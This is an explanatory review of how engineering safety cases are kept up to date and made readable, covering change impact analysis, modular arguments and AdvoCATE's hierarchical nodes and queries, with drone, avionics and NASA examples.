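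| Record the reasons for changes | Safety experts, according to Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Compare analysts' judgements of the same changes with and without the reasons |
| Regenerate arguments from project data (R1) | Researchers Denney and Pai | Change the data and compare the result with an engineer's own revision |
| Organise large arguments into modules and levels (R2) | Researchers Denney and Pai | Hide a fault at a lower level and see whether reviewers open that part |
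| Give each reader a suitable view (R3) | Researchers Denney and Pai, with feedback from NASA users | Ask job-related questions and compare the answers with those of people using the full diagram |
| Support analysis and review (R4) | Researchers Denney and Pai | Plant faults and count how many reviewers find with and without the tool |
| Use information from ordinary project tools | Researcher Almendra | Add a hazard to the issue tracker and see whether the case shows that nothing deals with it |
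| Store repeated information once | Carte, a regulator's employee | Correct a shared fact and search the case for the old version |

The tests are suggestions, and a buyer would still have to decide what result is good enough. Most measure what people can do with the tool, because a tool can have a feature that doesn't help much, as Linnosmaa found with ASCE's filters.

Practitioners and researchers also approached change differently. The practitioners wanted to know what a change affects. Denney and Pai mention this need, but none of their four requirements for AdvoCATE covers listing the affected claims. Under R1, AdvoCATE is supposed to deal with change by generating the argument again.

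### How large cases go out of date

DNV, a consultancy that reviews safety cases for North Sea oil and gas installations, reports in *The problem with safety cases* (2022) that operators usually add information without removing any, so a case often grows to more than 1,000 pages. In recent reviews and audits, DNV noticed that operators' procedures for managing change could often miss minor changes to the safety case. The cases were so long that it was difficult to find every passage a small modification affected.

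Major modifications had the opposite problem, because authors added far more detail about the new equipment than the case contained about the old. Drawings also caused errors. An operator would update the original drawing but leave an old copy in the safety case, and readers could not easily tell that the copy was out of date.

DNV doesn't give the number of audits or missed changes, and it sells a service that shortens safety cases, so it has an interest in describing long ones as a problem. But its account is specific and fits what practitioners told Cheng and colleagues about managing change. DNV reports cutting several cases from about 1,000 pages to about 300, which leaves fewer passages to update. Software could replace the copied drawings with links to the originals, but someone who understands the installation would still have to decide which pages to remove.

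### Following one change through a safety case

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang illustrate change impact analysis with DroneResponse, a system that uses drones in emergencies such as search and rescue. The drones must stay out of restricted airspace, where they could cause an accident with other aircraft. Under one safety requirement, UAV-1387, a drone flying autonomously must fetch data about restricted airspace from a system called LAANC.

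The original design requirement was to check this data continuously during flight. The developers replaced it with a cheaper check, once for each new flight path. The effects can spread upwards as follows:

1. *Code.* A program that fetches the data on demand replaces one that monitored it continuously.
2. *Design.* Design requirement UAV-1413 replaces UAV-1388.
3. *Safety requirement.* UAV-1387 stays the same, but the drone now meets it in a different way.
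4. *Basic fault.* UAV-1387 is there to prevent a fault in which the drone relies on out-of-date airspace data.
5. *Larger fault.* That fault can contribute to the drone flying itself into restricted airspace.
6. *Evidence.* The safety case cites the whole fault tree as evidence.
7. *Claim.* This evidence supports the claim that the system mitigates hazards due to airspace restrictions.

Nobody has edited the safety requirement, the fault tree or the claim, so a tool that only checked whether the cited fault tree had changed would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, a tool has to follow the links all the way down to the design.

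Whether the change is dangerous depends on facts outside the diagram. Suppose the authorities close an area while a drone is in the air. The old design would detect the closure, but the new one might not until somebody planned another path. If the authorities always announced closures an hour ahead and flights lasted ten minutes, the single check could be enough. An acceptance test might not show whether the change is dangerous either, because both designs could pass a test with a permanent no-fly zone.

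A recorded reason would help here. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang designed a Jira form that asks developers for their reasons, the alternatives and the arguments for each. They also built a prototype that asks developers to explain each piece of code they modify. If a developer wrote that closures are always announced in advance, a safety analyst would know which assumption to check. But the developer could be wrong, so the explanation is a starting point for the analysis, not evidence of safety.

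### Potential effects and false alarms

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) uses a distinction from earlier work by Kelly and McDermid. A part of a safety case is *potentially* affected if a change might invalidate it, and *actually* affected if the change does. In the drone example, the claim about airspace is potentially affected as soon as the design changes. If the single check is enough, the warning about that claim was a false alarm.

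False alarms are hard to avoid because links show that two things are related, but usually not how. The software build tool *Make* rebuilds a file when something it depends on is newer. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) applies the same idea to safety arguments. Authors annotate the argument, and software uses the annotations to highlight evidence that may be out of date. A check based only on versions would presumably raise the same alarm for a corrected spelling mistake as for a new braking algorithm.

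The number of alarms also depends on where the change occurs. In the 728-node example, a changed test report could affect the 11 nodes above it. A changed assumption on a third-level claim could affect 84 nodes, counting the claim and everything beneath it (80 nodes) and the nodes above it (four). If only four of those 84 needed to change, about 95% of the alarms would be false. An engineer would have to check all 84, and might start to ignore the tool if this happened every week.

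A tool could reduce false alarms by reporting only effects that were certain, but it would then miss others. Missed effects are more dangerous than false alarms because a false claim would remain in the case without warning. A test of a tool therefore has to count both false alarms and missed effects.

### What existing methods can do

Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 and found 26 methods for keeping safety cases up to date. Fifteen of the methods identify only the parts that a change affects directly. In the drone example, such a method might mark the evidence but leave someone to work out which claims depend on it. Eight also trace the effects further through the argument, and the other three regenerate the affected part.

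The reviewers rated 17 of the 26 methods as prone to false alarms. Only SANESAM, Dynamic Safety Cases and Checkable Safety Cases traced effects through the argument without this weakness. SANESAM handles only changes to the failure rates of hardware components, and Dynamic Safety Cases had no supporting tool. Two of the three reviewers had helped develop Checkable Safety Cases.

The review also lists ASCE, a commercial tool, as detecting changed or deleted source material but not tracing the effects through the argument. This suggests that the algorithm Emmet and Guerra described in 2005 had not become a documented feature. NOR-STA, another commercial tool, doesn't trace effects either, but it can recommend new branches of argument when engineers add something to a model of the system.

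None of the 26 methods handled a changed assumption about the system's context, so an engineer had to manually check every part of the argument that relied on it. This is a serious gap for large cases, where one assumption can apply to hundreds of nodes. Nine of the methods also gave no guidance on how to update the case after finding a problem.

Cârlan and colleagues based these ratings on publications and warn that they may have misunderstood some of the methods. They did not measure how many false alarms each method produced, and their criteria did not include missed effects. The review shows what each method attempts, but it can't show which one an engineer could rely on.

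### A test with two versions of a drone system

Cleland-Huang, one of the researchers behind the 2018 interviews, later worked on the problem of change with Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (2019) describes their tool, Safety Artifact Forest Analysis (SAFA), which identifies the parts of a safety case that a change affects.

SAFA collects the requirements, designs, code and tests linked to a hazard and arranges them in a tree. It compares the trees for two versions of the system, colouring additions green, deletions red and modifications blue. It also adds warnings and advice. For instance, if someone changes an assumption, it displays advice to inspect everything below that assumption in the tree, which is helpful, although the analyst still has to do the inspection.

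The group first tried SAFA on two versions of Dronology, a system for controlling small drones that had grown from 146 requirements to 185 between the versions. Two researchers who had worked on Dronology looked for changes that could affect 13 hazards and found some for eight of them. SAFA displayed all the changes they listed and gave the intended warnings. This shows that the software worked as designed on a project with well-maintained links, although colleagues of SAFA's developers had written the list it was checked against.

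Ten people with industry experience then examined six hazards each, three by comparing the old and new trees side by side and three using SAFA's coloured view. They identified 80.6% of the potential problems with the separate trees. With the coloured view, they noticed every marked change and took less time, and nine of the ten preferred it.

Unusually, the experiment tested people as well as software, and it gives good evidence that highlighting changes helps people notice them. But noticing a change is easier than judging whether it is dangerous. The researchers also left out one hazard because its tree was too big to analyse within ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the largest trees.

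*SAFA* (2022) describes a later version of the tool that uses machine learning to generate the trees and warns users when important items are missing. In 2023, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang proposed connecting SAFA to fault trees and safety cases. They illustrated the proposal with the DroneResponse example but did not test it with users, and they still listed telling harmless changes from harmful ones as an open problem.

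### Generating the argument again

AdvoCATE can instead regenerate the affected part of the argument. In the battery example, an author could write a pattern with one claim for each failure mode. If engineers added a third failure mode to their analysis, AdvoCATE could fill in the pattern again and produce a third claim, so nobody would have to find the right place in the diagram and add the claim by hand.

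According to Cârlan and colleagues, however, AdvoCATE's patterns refer to parts of the system by name, without linking directly to the engineers' models. AdvoCATE can detect out-of-date results from software verification, but the user has to decide whether a change matters and whether to fill in the pattern again. A method that Hawkins helped develop uses direct links, but it requires regenerating the argument after any change to a linked model, even one that does not affect safety.

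Generation also works only for the parts of an argument that follow a pattern. The third battery claim would appear automatically, but an engineer would still have to find evidence for it and check that the spare battery did not share the new failure mode. Reviewers who had approved the previous version would need to know which nodes were new, so a tool that regenerates arguments must be able to compare versions, as ASCE can.

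## Does dividing a safety case into modules make it manageable?

A module is a separately stored part of a safety case that other parts refer to instead of repeating. Dividing a case into modules lets several teams write it at once, and can limit how much they have to revisit after a change. But the evidence for these benefits comes mostly from people who helped develop the method, and it includes no measured savings. There is even less evidence that modules help reviewers.

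### How modules refer to one another

The battery argument described earlier assumes that the spare battery fails independently of the primary one, and gives no support for this. Suppose another team has studied the faults that could disable both batteries, and has argued in a module of its own that they fail independently. Under the rules of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, the two teams could connect their work like this:

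1. *Public claim.* The other team marks its claim as public, using a small symbol in the corner of the goal. This tells authors of other modules that they can refer to it.
2. *Away goal.* The battery team replaces its assumption with an *away goal*, a node that repeats the public claim word for word and names the module it comes from. The battery team can't add support beneath the away goal, because the support belongs in the other module.
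3. *Contract.* The battery argument also has an undeveloped claim about thermal runaway, which is overheating that feeds on itself. If the battery's supplier is going to deal with this, the team can mark the claim "to be supported by contract". The *contract* later records which of the supplier's claims meets the need.
4. *Module view.* An overview, which the GSN standard calls the architecture view, hides the individual nodes and shows only the modules, the contracts and the arrows between them. One arrow can stand for a single link or for fifty.

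A contract can be a table if the two claims match exactly, but often they won't. For example, the supplier might claim only that a circuit disconnects any battery pack that gets too hot, and somebody would have to argue that this is enough to deal with thermal runaway. In that case, the working group recommends writing the contract as a small GSN argument.

### A collision avoidance system in six modules

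Denney and Pai used modules in the safety case for a real system called ground-based detect and avoid, which helps unmanned aircraft keep away from other traffic. Radar monitors the area near the unmanned aircraft's flight corridor for intruding aircraft, and the unmanned aircraft's operators follow procedures for avoiding them. One procedure is to enter the corridor only when the radar detects no intruders in the airspace it covers. The safety case is an argument that the system detects and avoids intruders and creates no additional hazards for other users of the airspace.

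| Module | Subject |
|---|---|
| Top level | The overall argument |
| Detection | Whether the system meets its requirements for detecting intruders; contains a further module on the reliability of the equipment |
| Avoidance | Whether the system meets its requirements for avoiding them |
| Hazard mitigation | Hazards of the detect-and-avoid system itself |
| Threat volume | Whether the defined volume of airspace is adequate for the mission |
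| Flight phases | Six separate arguments, from taxiing and take-off to leaving the corridor on the way back |

In the module view, the top-level module relies on detection, avoidance and hazard mitigation, and avoidance relies on the flight phases. Context links connect the avoidance, detection and threat volume modules. A newcomer can learn this from a few boxes before reading any of the arguments.

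One of those context links comes from an away goal, G17, in the avoidance module. It refers to a claim in the detection module, because the operators can't avoid an aircraft that the radar has missed. Denney and Pai also show part of the avoidance argument without modules, where they assume that the radar reliably detects and tracks intruders. A reviewer who doubted that assumption would find no argument supporting it. G17 presumably serves the same purpose in the modular version, but the reviewer can follow it into the detection module, and from there into the module on equipment reliability.

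### Keeping the overview up to date

If an author deletes G17 and no other link connects the two modules, the arrow between them in the module view becomes wrong. AdvoCATE can either regenerate the view after each edit to the modules or mark the view as inconsistent and leave the author to correct it.

When Denney and Pai described the tool, it could not update the modules from the module view, so an author who changed the view had to make the corresponding changes in the modules by hand. This direction is harder to automate because an arrow from hazard mitigation to the threat volume, for example, doesn't specify which claim needs support or which claim provides it. ASCE's module add-on avoids the problem because it only compares the plan with the actual links.

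Modules also did not work with some of AdvoCATE's other features for managing large cases. A query could search only one diagram at a time, so someone who had split a 500-node case into ten modules would presumably have had to run the same query ten times. Users could not combine modules with hierarchical nodes either, each of which stands for a whole fragment of the argument and can be opened or closed.

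### Why Kelly wants an architecture

In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly argues that a large safety case needs an overall design first, especially since several teams or companies usually write it. He compares it to a skyscraper, which also needs a design first, unlike a tree house, which people can build one piece at a time without much of a plan.

His design, the *safety case architecture*, consists of the modules, what each shows to the others, and the dependencies between them. For every module, the authors list the claims it supports, the evidence it presents, the context it defines, and everything it needs from other modules. When one module can meet another's need, the teams record this in a contract.

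Kelly's two main reasons for dividing a safety case into modules are that teams can write them at the same time and that a change inside one need not affect the others. If engineers replaced the radar in the detect-and-avoid system, the detection team would have to revise its argument, but the avoidance argument could stay as it was, provided the new radar supported the same public claims in the same context.

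The second benefit also depends on the regulator. Kelly points out that certification has traditionally meant accepting a single case for the whole system at one point in time. If the regulator insists on reviewing everything again after each change, a company saves little by showing that most modules are unaffected.

Kelly also warns about the risks of dividing a safety case. Safety is not a "sum of parts" property, because components that are safe separately can interact dangerously. Two teams may each think the other has covered a hazard, or both may do the same work. A weak module can also undermine stronger ones that rely on it.

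#### Where to draw the boundaries

The simplest way to divide a case is to give each component its own module, which often matches how companies have divided the engineering work. Kelly also considers dividing it by safety function or by hazard. Dividing by hazard would let a reader find most of the argument about one hazard in one place. But a hazard can involve several components, so a company might have to organise its teams around hazards to write the case. Dividing by component may therefore be easiest for authors but inconvenient for reviewers.

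Engineers at Westland Helicopters wrote a preliminary safety case for replacing a Merlin helicopter's mechanical flight controls with electronic ones. Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly report in *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction* that the team first tried to give each supplier a single point where it could add its argument and evidence. This distorted the overall argument, particularly when a supplier had to provide evidence about both its product and its development process.

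The team concluded that it was better to design the argument first and then decide who would provide each piece of evidence. If a supplier had to contribute in several places, a contract could record how its work supported the main argument. This is practical evidence against dividing the argument along company boundaries, though it comes from one project.

### Checking that the modules fit together

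The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends four checks whenever authors connect modules:

- One module's public claims provide at least some of the support that the other module needs.
- The context and assumptions of both claims are compatible.
- Everything that an away goal or similar node refers to exists in the other module.
- The support is sufficient.

Software can easily check that references exist, but the other checks mostly need human judgement. The working group calls recording context "perhaps the most critical aspect" of using modules effectively. In its example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the module supporting it covers only Monday to Friday. The contract between them is invalid, even though the supporting argument may be good. A less obvious mismatch would be test evidence from a processor that runs at a different speed from the finished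 system's.

The detect-and-avoid case could have the same problem. Suppose the detection team and the avoidance team used different definitions of the threat volume. The away goal would still repeat the detection team's claim word for word, and a tool would report no error in the link. But the radar might not cover all the airspace the avoidance team had in mind. Defining the threat volume in its own module, which the others refer to, makes this mistake less likely.

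A module's interface is its published list of claims and needs. Because a claim also inherits context from higher up in the argument, the working group wants the interface to include all the context that applies to those claims and needs.

Cutting the 728-node example from earlier at its third level of claims produces nine modules of 80 nodes each, plus a top module of 17 nodes, nine of which are away goals. This raises the total slightly, to 737 nodes. If each claim had one assumption, each of the nine modules would inherit two from the top module. The reviewer would have to check these 18 assumptions against the modules below and still read everything inside those modules.

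Modules could make it easier to look for unrecorded dependencies. Nobody could examine all 29,403 pairs of bottom-level claims in this example, but the nine modules form only 36 pairs. A review team could ask whether one module in each pair might depend on the other, though they would need to know both modules well to answer. In the CERN case, an away goal would have been a good way to record that the argument about absorbing the beam depended on its density, but it would not have helped anyone discover that dependency.

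### The UK avionics trial

The most relevant industrial trial took place in Britain in the 2000s. The Ministry of Defence paid the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of five companies including BAE Systems, to write a modular safety case for the software in an aircraft's mission computer. The aircraft project was writing a conventional safety case for the same software at the same time. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the results.

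The companies wanted the cost of recertifying a system after a change to depend on the size of the change. Their analysis had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, this cost depended on the size of the whole system and often approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification.

Two safety cases for the same software would have made an unusually good comparison, but Fenn and colleagues give no hours, costs or review times for either. They include a graph in which the cost of recertification falls to match the size of the change, but they label this a future aim. The process for reassessing only the affected modules was still immature, so the trial covered writing a modular case but not updating one. It showed that engineers could write such a case for a real computer of this type, but not that this saved money.

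Some of the practical lessons are more informative:

- *Away goals can spread changes.* Fenn and colleagues describe them as "hard-wired" links, because a change to the argument in one module can force the authors of another to update their references. With a contract in between, only the contract has to change. The drawback is that a reader then has to go through the contract to find the supporting claim.
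- *Tables made poor contracts.* The engineers found it difficult to fit all the reasons why a contract was valid into a table, so they wrote contracts in GSN.
- *Too many modules confused readers.* As the number of modules grew, the structure could distract readers from the main argument. The engineers dealt with this by placing modules inside other modules and preventing outside modules from referring to the inner ones. They report that this was effective, but do not describe a test.

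#### The extra work

Modules also required more analysis at the start. For each piece of software, the engineers recorded what it guaranteed and what it depended on. One program might guarantee a correct output only if two others supplied correct inputs, and each of those could have dependencies of its own. The engineers identified these dependencies by hand from existing design information. They considered this adequate for the system in the trial, but Fenn and colleagues recommend a more formal method for higher-risk systems, because the safety argument is valid only if the list of dependencies is complete.

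They therefore recommend modules mainly for large, complex systems that engineers expect to change. In a small system, modules may never save as much work as they take to set up. A project also needs trained people, a supportive customer and adequate tools.

Denney and Pai likewise warn that dividing a large argument into modules without adequate tools increases the effort. They cite Kelly and Bates's 2005 paper for a Ministry of Defence symposium, *The Costs, Benefits, and Risks Associated With Pattern-Based and Modular Safety Case Development*, but repeat no figures from it, and the paper does not seem to be readily available. Neither group gives a figure that a company could use to decide whether modules are worth the extra effort.

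### Do reviewers benefit?

Fenn and colleagues expect modules to help assessors as well as authors. An assessor could review each module when its team finished it, spreading the work over a longer period, and could trace the argument to design details more easily. The prediction is reasonable, but they quote no assessor and report no review of the modular case.

In a review, the Merlin team presented 26 pages of GSN diagrams to Ministry of Defence representatives in 30 minutes. Chinneck and colleagues report that both technical and non-technical staff found the document easy to understand. Reviewers could also easily see what had changed since the previous meeting. But this is evidence for GSN, not for modules, which the team had only recommended for the suppliers' later contributions. The presentation also allowed little more than a minute per page, which is enough time to explain an argument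 but not to check it.

The team says two simpler measures made the case easier to navigate. It grouped the hazards by the function they affected, so that the diagram did not split into a branch for every hazard at once. It also added a table showing which hazards belonged to which function. A company could try both before taking on the extra work of dividing the case into modules.

Kelly helped write both papers, and no independent researchers appear to have compared how well people review modular and undivided versions of the same case. Modules can also make a reviewer's job harder. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group allows a supplier to publish only a module's interface and keep the argument inside private, for example to protect its intellectual property. An assessor given only the interface could check whether the supplier's claims fitted the rest of the case, but would have to trust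 that the claims were true.

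## Can a tool show each reader only the part they need?

AdvoCATE has two ways to reduce what a reader sees without splitting the case into modules. A hierarchical node stands for a whole fragment of the argument, and readers can open or close it. A query selects the nodes that meet some condition, such as every claim about a regulation, and displays them as a view. In published examples, closing nodes reduced a diagram from 45 nodes to 6, and a query reduced another from 123 to 10. But both methods can hide an assumption that the reader needs. The papers that introduce them report no test of whether readers work faster or make fewer mistakes.

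### An argument as a labelled graph

Software can only hide part of an argument safely if it has a precise definition of an argument. Denney and Pai define an *argument structure* as a set of nodes, four labels for each node, and a relation that links the nodes. The battery diagram described earlier provides an example of each part:

| Part | What it records | In the battery diagram |
|---|---|---|
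| *N* | The set of nodes | Nine nodes |
| *type* | Goal, strategy, evidence, context, assumption or justification | *type*(G3) = goal |
| *description* | The node's text | *description*(S2) = "argument of redundancy" |
| *metadata* | A set of tags, which can be empty | An author could tag G3 with a level of risk |
| *status* | Whether the node is undeveloped | *status*(G3) = undeveloped |
| → | The links | S1 → G2 |

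The notation *n* ⇝ *m* means that *m* is either *n* itself or somewhere below it. For example, G1 ⇝ E1, because a reader can get from G1 to E1 through S1 and G2.

The structure has to obey several rules:

- The links form no loops, and no node has more than one node directly above it.
- The top node is a goal.
- Only goals and strategies have links leading out of them.
- A goal can't link directly to another goal, and a strategy can't link directly to evidence or another strategy.
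- Only goals and strategies can be undeveloped.

The battery diagram follows all of these rules, which are stricter than ordinary GSN practice. In ordinary practice, authors often use one item of evidence to support several claims or leave out the strategy between two goals. AdvoCATE allows both, and can display a warning.

The definition places almost no restrictions on the text inside a node, so software can detect that nothing supports G3 but can't determine whether the short circuit analysis under G2 is sound.

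### Collapsing part of an argument

Hierarchical nodes add a second relation, *n* < *m*, which means that *n* is inside *m*. There are three kinds:

- A *hierarchical goal* contains a fragment that starts with a claim and ends in claims or evidence.
- A *hierarchical strategy* contains one or more steps of reasoning between a claim and the claims that support it.
- *Hierarchical evidence* contains a finished argument, which starts with a strategy and leads to evidence on every path.

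In *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside set out which fragments an author may enclose in a hierarchical node. The fragment must be connected and have a single top node. If it includes two nodes on the same path, it must also include everything between them. One hierarchical node can contain another, but they can't partly overlap. Any context, assumption or justification that belongs to an enclosed node goes in with it.

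In the battery diagram, an author could enclose S1, J1, G2 and E1 in a hierarchical strategy. Closing it would reduce the diagram from nine nodes to six and leave G3, the unsupported claim about thermal runaway, visible below. If engineers later found evidence for G3, the author could enclose G3 and its evidence too, and the whole branch would become hierarchical evidence.

A fragment's contents determine which kind of hierarchical node it becomes, and Denney and colleagues prove that no fragment fits more than one kind. They also prove that software can remove the hierarchical nodes and recover the original argument, so collapsing a diagram can't delete or reconnect anything. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the software, not whether a reader of the collapsed diagram will notice a problem.

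#### From 45 nodes to 6

Denney and colleagues apply the method to a version of the detect-and-avoid system's avoidance argument that has no modules. Its top claim, G7, is that the system acceptably avoids intruding aircraft. One branch covers operators' procedures, and the other covers the technical side, including the unmanned aircraft's airworthiness and a transponder that transmits its altitude.

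| State of the diagram | Visible nodes |
|---|---|
| No hierarchical nodes | 45 |
| The two main branches open, with the six hierarchical nodes inside them closed | 20 |
| Both main branches closed | 6 |

These figures leave out the frames that AdvoCATE draws around open nodes. The last six nodes, which a newcomer could read in a minute, are G7, a definition of acceptable performance, the strategy that splits the argument into two branches, a description of the airspace, and a closed goal for each branch.

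The closed goals contain the other 41 nodes, including the argument's only two assumptions. These are that the unmanned aircraft is airworthy and that the radar reliably detects and tracks intruders. A reviewer might well want to question the radar first, but the six-node diagram does not mention it. Both assumptions reappear in the 20-node version.

Assumptions and context disappear because the designers put them inside hierarchical nodes. Denney and Whiteside considered leaving them outside but decided this would make the diagram too cluttered. They suggested that a future version could let users choose. A slightly more crowded diagram that kept the assumptions visible would probably be better for a reviewer.

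The description of a closed node can also be misleading. The top claim in the procedures branch is that the procedures are "acceptable for avoiding" intruders. When the branch is closed, readers see a hand-written description of the hierarchical node instead, and it makes the stronger claim that the procedures assure avoidance. AdvoCATE checks the structure of the fragment inside the node, but not whether the description matches the fragment's meaning.

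AdvoCATE treats a hierarchical node as undeveloped if any node inside it is undeveloped, so a reader can see from the closed diagram that something is missing, but has to open the node to find out what. In the avoidance argument, an incomplete strategy about communicating with other air traffic also prevented that part from being packaged as hierarchical evidence.

#### What a reviewer still has to open

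The author also decides which parts are important enough to leave visible. In an argument about the autopilot of Swift, a NASA unmanned aircraft, Denney and Whiteside hide two claims that the developer considered trivial: that the software initialises the autopilot properly and that it defines the waypoints properly. Hiding them helps a reader who wants the main line of reasoning, but a reviewer looking for software faults might want to start with them.

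Denney and Whiteside used the same technique to make AutoCert's proof about the ailerons readable. They hid the minor conditions, leaving a chain that follows the autopilot's calculation backwards from the aileron setting to the desired roll and then the desired heading. They say this makes the proof clearer to an expert who knows the system. An outside assessor might benefit less.

Denney and colleagues accept that someone still has to review the entire case. In the 728-node example, an author could make a hierarchical goal for each of the nine third-level claims and each of the 81 fifth-level claims inside them. The diagram would then open with 17 visible nodes, and a reader could follow one branch down to its evidence with no more than 40 on screen at once. But a reviewer checking the whole argument would have to open all 90 hierarchical goals.

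Each time a reader opens a node, AdvoCATE also rearranges the affected part of the diagram so that the enlarged node does not cover its neighbours. The reader presumably then has to find their place again.

### Selecting nodes with a query

A hierarchical node helps only if the author has grouped what the reader wants to see. Someone checking compliance with a regulation may need claims from several branches, and queries are better suited to finding them.

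Queries rely on metadata, including tags that authors can define themselves. For example, a *risk* tag can record a severity from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect" and a likelihood from "frequent" to "extremely improbable". Other tags can link a claim to a requirement, a hazard or a regulation.

Denney and Pai demonstrate a query on another part of the Swift safety case. The top claim in this part is that the aircraft's design and operation deal with the hazard of its nose unexpectedly pitching down during descent and landing, which could destroy the aircraft and damage the runway. The diagram of this part has 123 nodes, only five of which are evidence.

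Denney and Pai, in *Automated Assurance Cases*, a set of slides, start with a question in plain words: which parts of the argument address two US aviation regulations, 14 CFR 23.73 and 23.75? The first of these concerns approach speeds. They interpret the question as a request for every claim tagged with either regulation, plus everything below it. A more general version, in the AdvoCATE Query Language (AQL), asks for claims tagged with any regulation:

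`isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation) | isBelow(isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation))`

The symbol `&` means "and", and `|` means "or". The part before `|` selects the tagged goals, and the part after it selects the nodes below them. If *R* is the set of tagged goals, the view *V* is:

*V* = { *n* in *N* : *r* ⇝ *n* for some *r* in *R* }

AdvoCATE returns ten nodes in two pieces:

- G3, goal: the aircraft does not exceed the required rate of descent
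  - *supported by* S3, strategy: argument over the allocated requirements
    - *in context of* C4, context: table showing which part of the system must meet each requirement
    - *supported by* G4, goal: rapid thrust reduction does not occur
- G7, goal: the aircraft's speed stays close enough to the target approach speed
  - *in context of* C7, C8 and C9, context: the safety requirement, the approach speed and the landing profile
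  - *supported by* S4, strategy: argument over the allocated requirements
    - *supported by* G8, goal: the propulsion system maintains the airspeed required during descent

Neither piece contains any evidence. The safety case included claims related to the regulations, but G4 and G8 had no support yet. This gap would be easy to miss in the full diagram, where other branches end in a design review, wind tunnel data and a software proof. An assessor who wanted more detail could follow the links from these ten nodes to the documents behind them.

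The assessor can narrow the view further by naming a regulation in the query. If the assessor asks only about approach speeds, AdvoCATE returns the six nodes that start with G7.

#### What the view leaves out

This query selects nothing above G3 and G7, so it misses an assumption near the top of the full diagram that nobody attempts an automated landing in a crosswind. The claims about descent rate and approach speed inherit that assumption, but an assessor who saw only the ten nodes would not know that the claims exclude such landings. A safer query would also select the assumptions and context that the tagged claims inherit.

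The two pieces also look unconnected, although both support the same top claim. To show the connection, AdvoCATE can add placeholders, which Denney and Pai call *concealment nodes*. Each one stands for a group of nodes that did not match the query and shows how many goals, strategies and items of evidence the group contains.

That number leaves out assumptions, justifications and context. In the Swift example, the view hides 113 nodes, but placeholders for all of them would give a total of only 63. The other 50 are context nodes, justifications and all eight of the diagram's assumptions. Adding a separate count of hidden assumptions would be a simple improvement.

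Placeholders are also optional. The published picture of this view has none, so a reader who saw only that picture could not tell that another 113 nodes existed.

### Queries or hand-picked views?

In ASCE, authors choose the nodes for a view by hand. AdvoCATE saves a view's query with the diagram, and Denney and Pai report that a change to the diagram or to any view appears in all the others. If an author adds a claim about another regulation and tags it, the regulation view automatically includes it.

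Choosing by hand also has an advantage, because an engineer who knows that crosswinds affect landing can include that assumption in the view without working out how to describe it in a query. Hand-picked views make sense for a one-off presentation, while queries are better for questions that will be asked again after every revision.

AdvoCATE can also show or hide individual nodes, their descendants and the paths to them. Denney and Pai describe a simpler approach in another tool, the Safety Case Toolkit, where a reviewer selects a node and chooses how many levels below it to display. This needs no tags, but the reviewer has to know where to start and could miss assumptions higher up.

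Queries can produce text as well as diagrams. In Denney and Pai's prototype, an author writes a report template containing fixed text and queries, and AdvoCATE fills in the query results from the argument. This could help practitioners who want to combine diagrams with prose and tables, because the software could regenerate the text after a change.

### When the tags are wrong

If nobody had tagged G7 in the Swift case, the query would have returned only the four nodes about the rate of descent, and the result would have looked just as complete. Similarly, an empty result could mean either that the case contains no such claims or that nobody has tagged them.

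Even a low rate of tagging errors can leave many views incomplete. Suppose 20 claims concern regulations, and authors tag each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the view contains all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one view in three would omit at least one claim.

Tagging by hand would also take a long time in the largest cases. Denney and Pai report that colleagues at NASA used AdvoCATE to turn more than 500 requirements for a model of a twin-engine airliner into an argument with over 2,000 nodes. Software that generates nodes from a table could also copy the tags from it. That would avoid tagging mistakes by tired authors, but a mistake in the table would carry over into the argument.

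A view can also be incomplete because the person who wrote the query overlooked something. Reviewers can therefore best use it to answer a specific question, such as whether the case covers a particular regulation. It is much less suitable as a substitute for reading the argument.

### Searching more than the argument

In the version that Denney and Pai described, a query could cover only one diagram and did not work with hierarchical nodes.

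*Ontology-integrated Model-based Assurance Cases* (2020) describes a later extension that gives AdvoCATE an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of the things in a system and the relations between them. Users can then query hazards, requirements and evidence as well as arguments.

The paper's example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed and looks for objects such as mines. Software called the autonomous planner decides its path. One query finds which of the planner's requirements exist because a right-hand fin might stick open or a left-hand fin might come off. AdvoCATE goes from the fins to the hazards that involve them, then to the measures that deal with those hazards, and finally to the requirements. An engineer who wanted to change the planner could use the results to see which safety measures the change might affect.

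Another query returns claims about the vehicle's machine-learning controller that have at least one item of verification evidence somewhere below them. This is a weak test of whether a claim has enough support. The top claim about the battery would pass a similar test because of its short circuit analysis, even though nothing supports the claim about thermal runaway. The query also identifies the controller by its name in the claim's text, so it would miss claims that use a different name. Authors who take their terms from the ontology would avoid this problem, which resembles the inconsistent wording that confused reviewers of the CERN case.

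In 2020, the extension let users run broader searches but could not display the results graphically. *Ontology-integrated Model-based Assurance Cases* lists graphical views as future work.

Researchers have built similar searches in other tools. *Querying Automotive System Models and Safety Artifacts* (2020) describes queries that cover a car's design models, hazard analyses and safety case together, and applies them to a lane-keeping assist system.

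#### Has AdvoCATE 2.0 removed the limits?

It is unclear whether queries now work with modules and hierarchical nodes. Neither the Safety Critical Systems Club's entry for version 2.0 nor NASA's undated feature list, *AdvoCATE*, mentions queries or hierarchical nodes. Both are short summaries, so the omission doesn't show that NASA has dropped the features. Someone considering the tool could check NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022), which covers version 2.0, or ask NASA for a demonstration on a case with several modules.

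### Do readers find things faster?

Denney and Pai do not report a user study of either method, nor do the two earlier papers on hierarchical nodes. Denney and colleagues say only that they believe a hierarchical diagram may be easier to understand during a review. The reductions from 45 nodes to 6 and from 123 to 10 show that the diagrams got smaller, but not that readers performed better. A reader could finish sooner with a smaller diagram just because it left out the difficult part.

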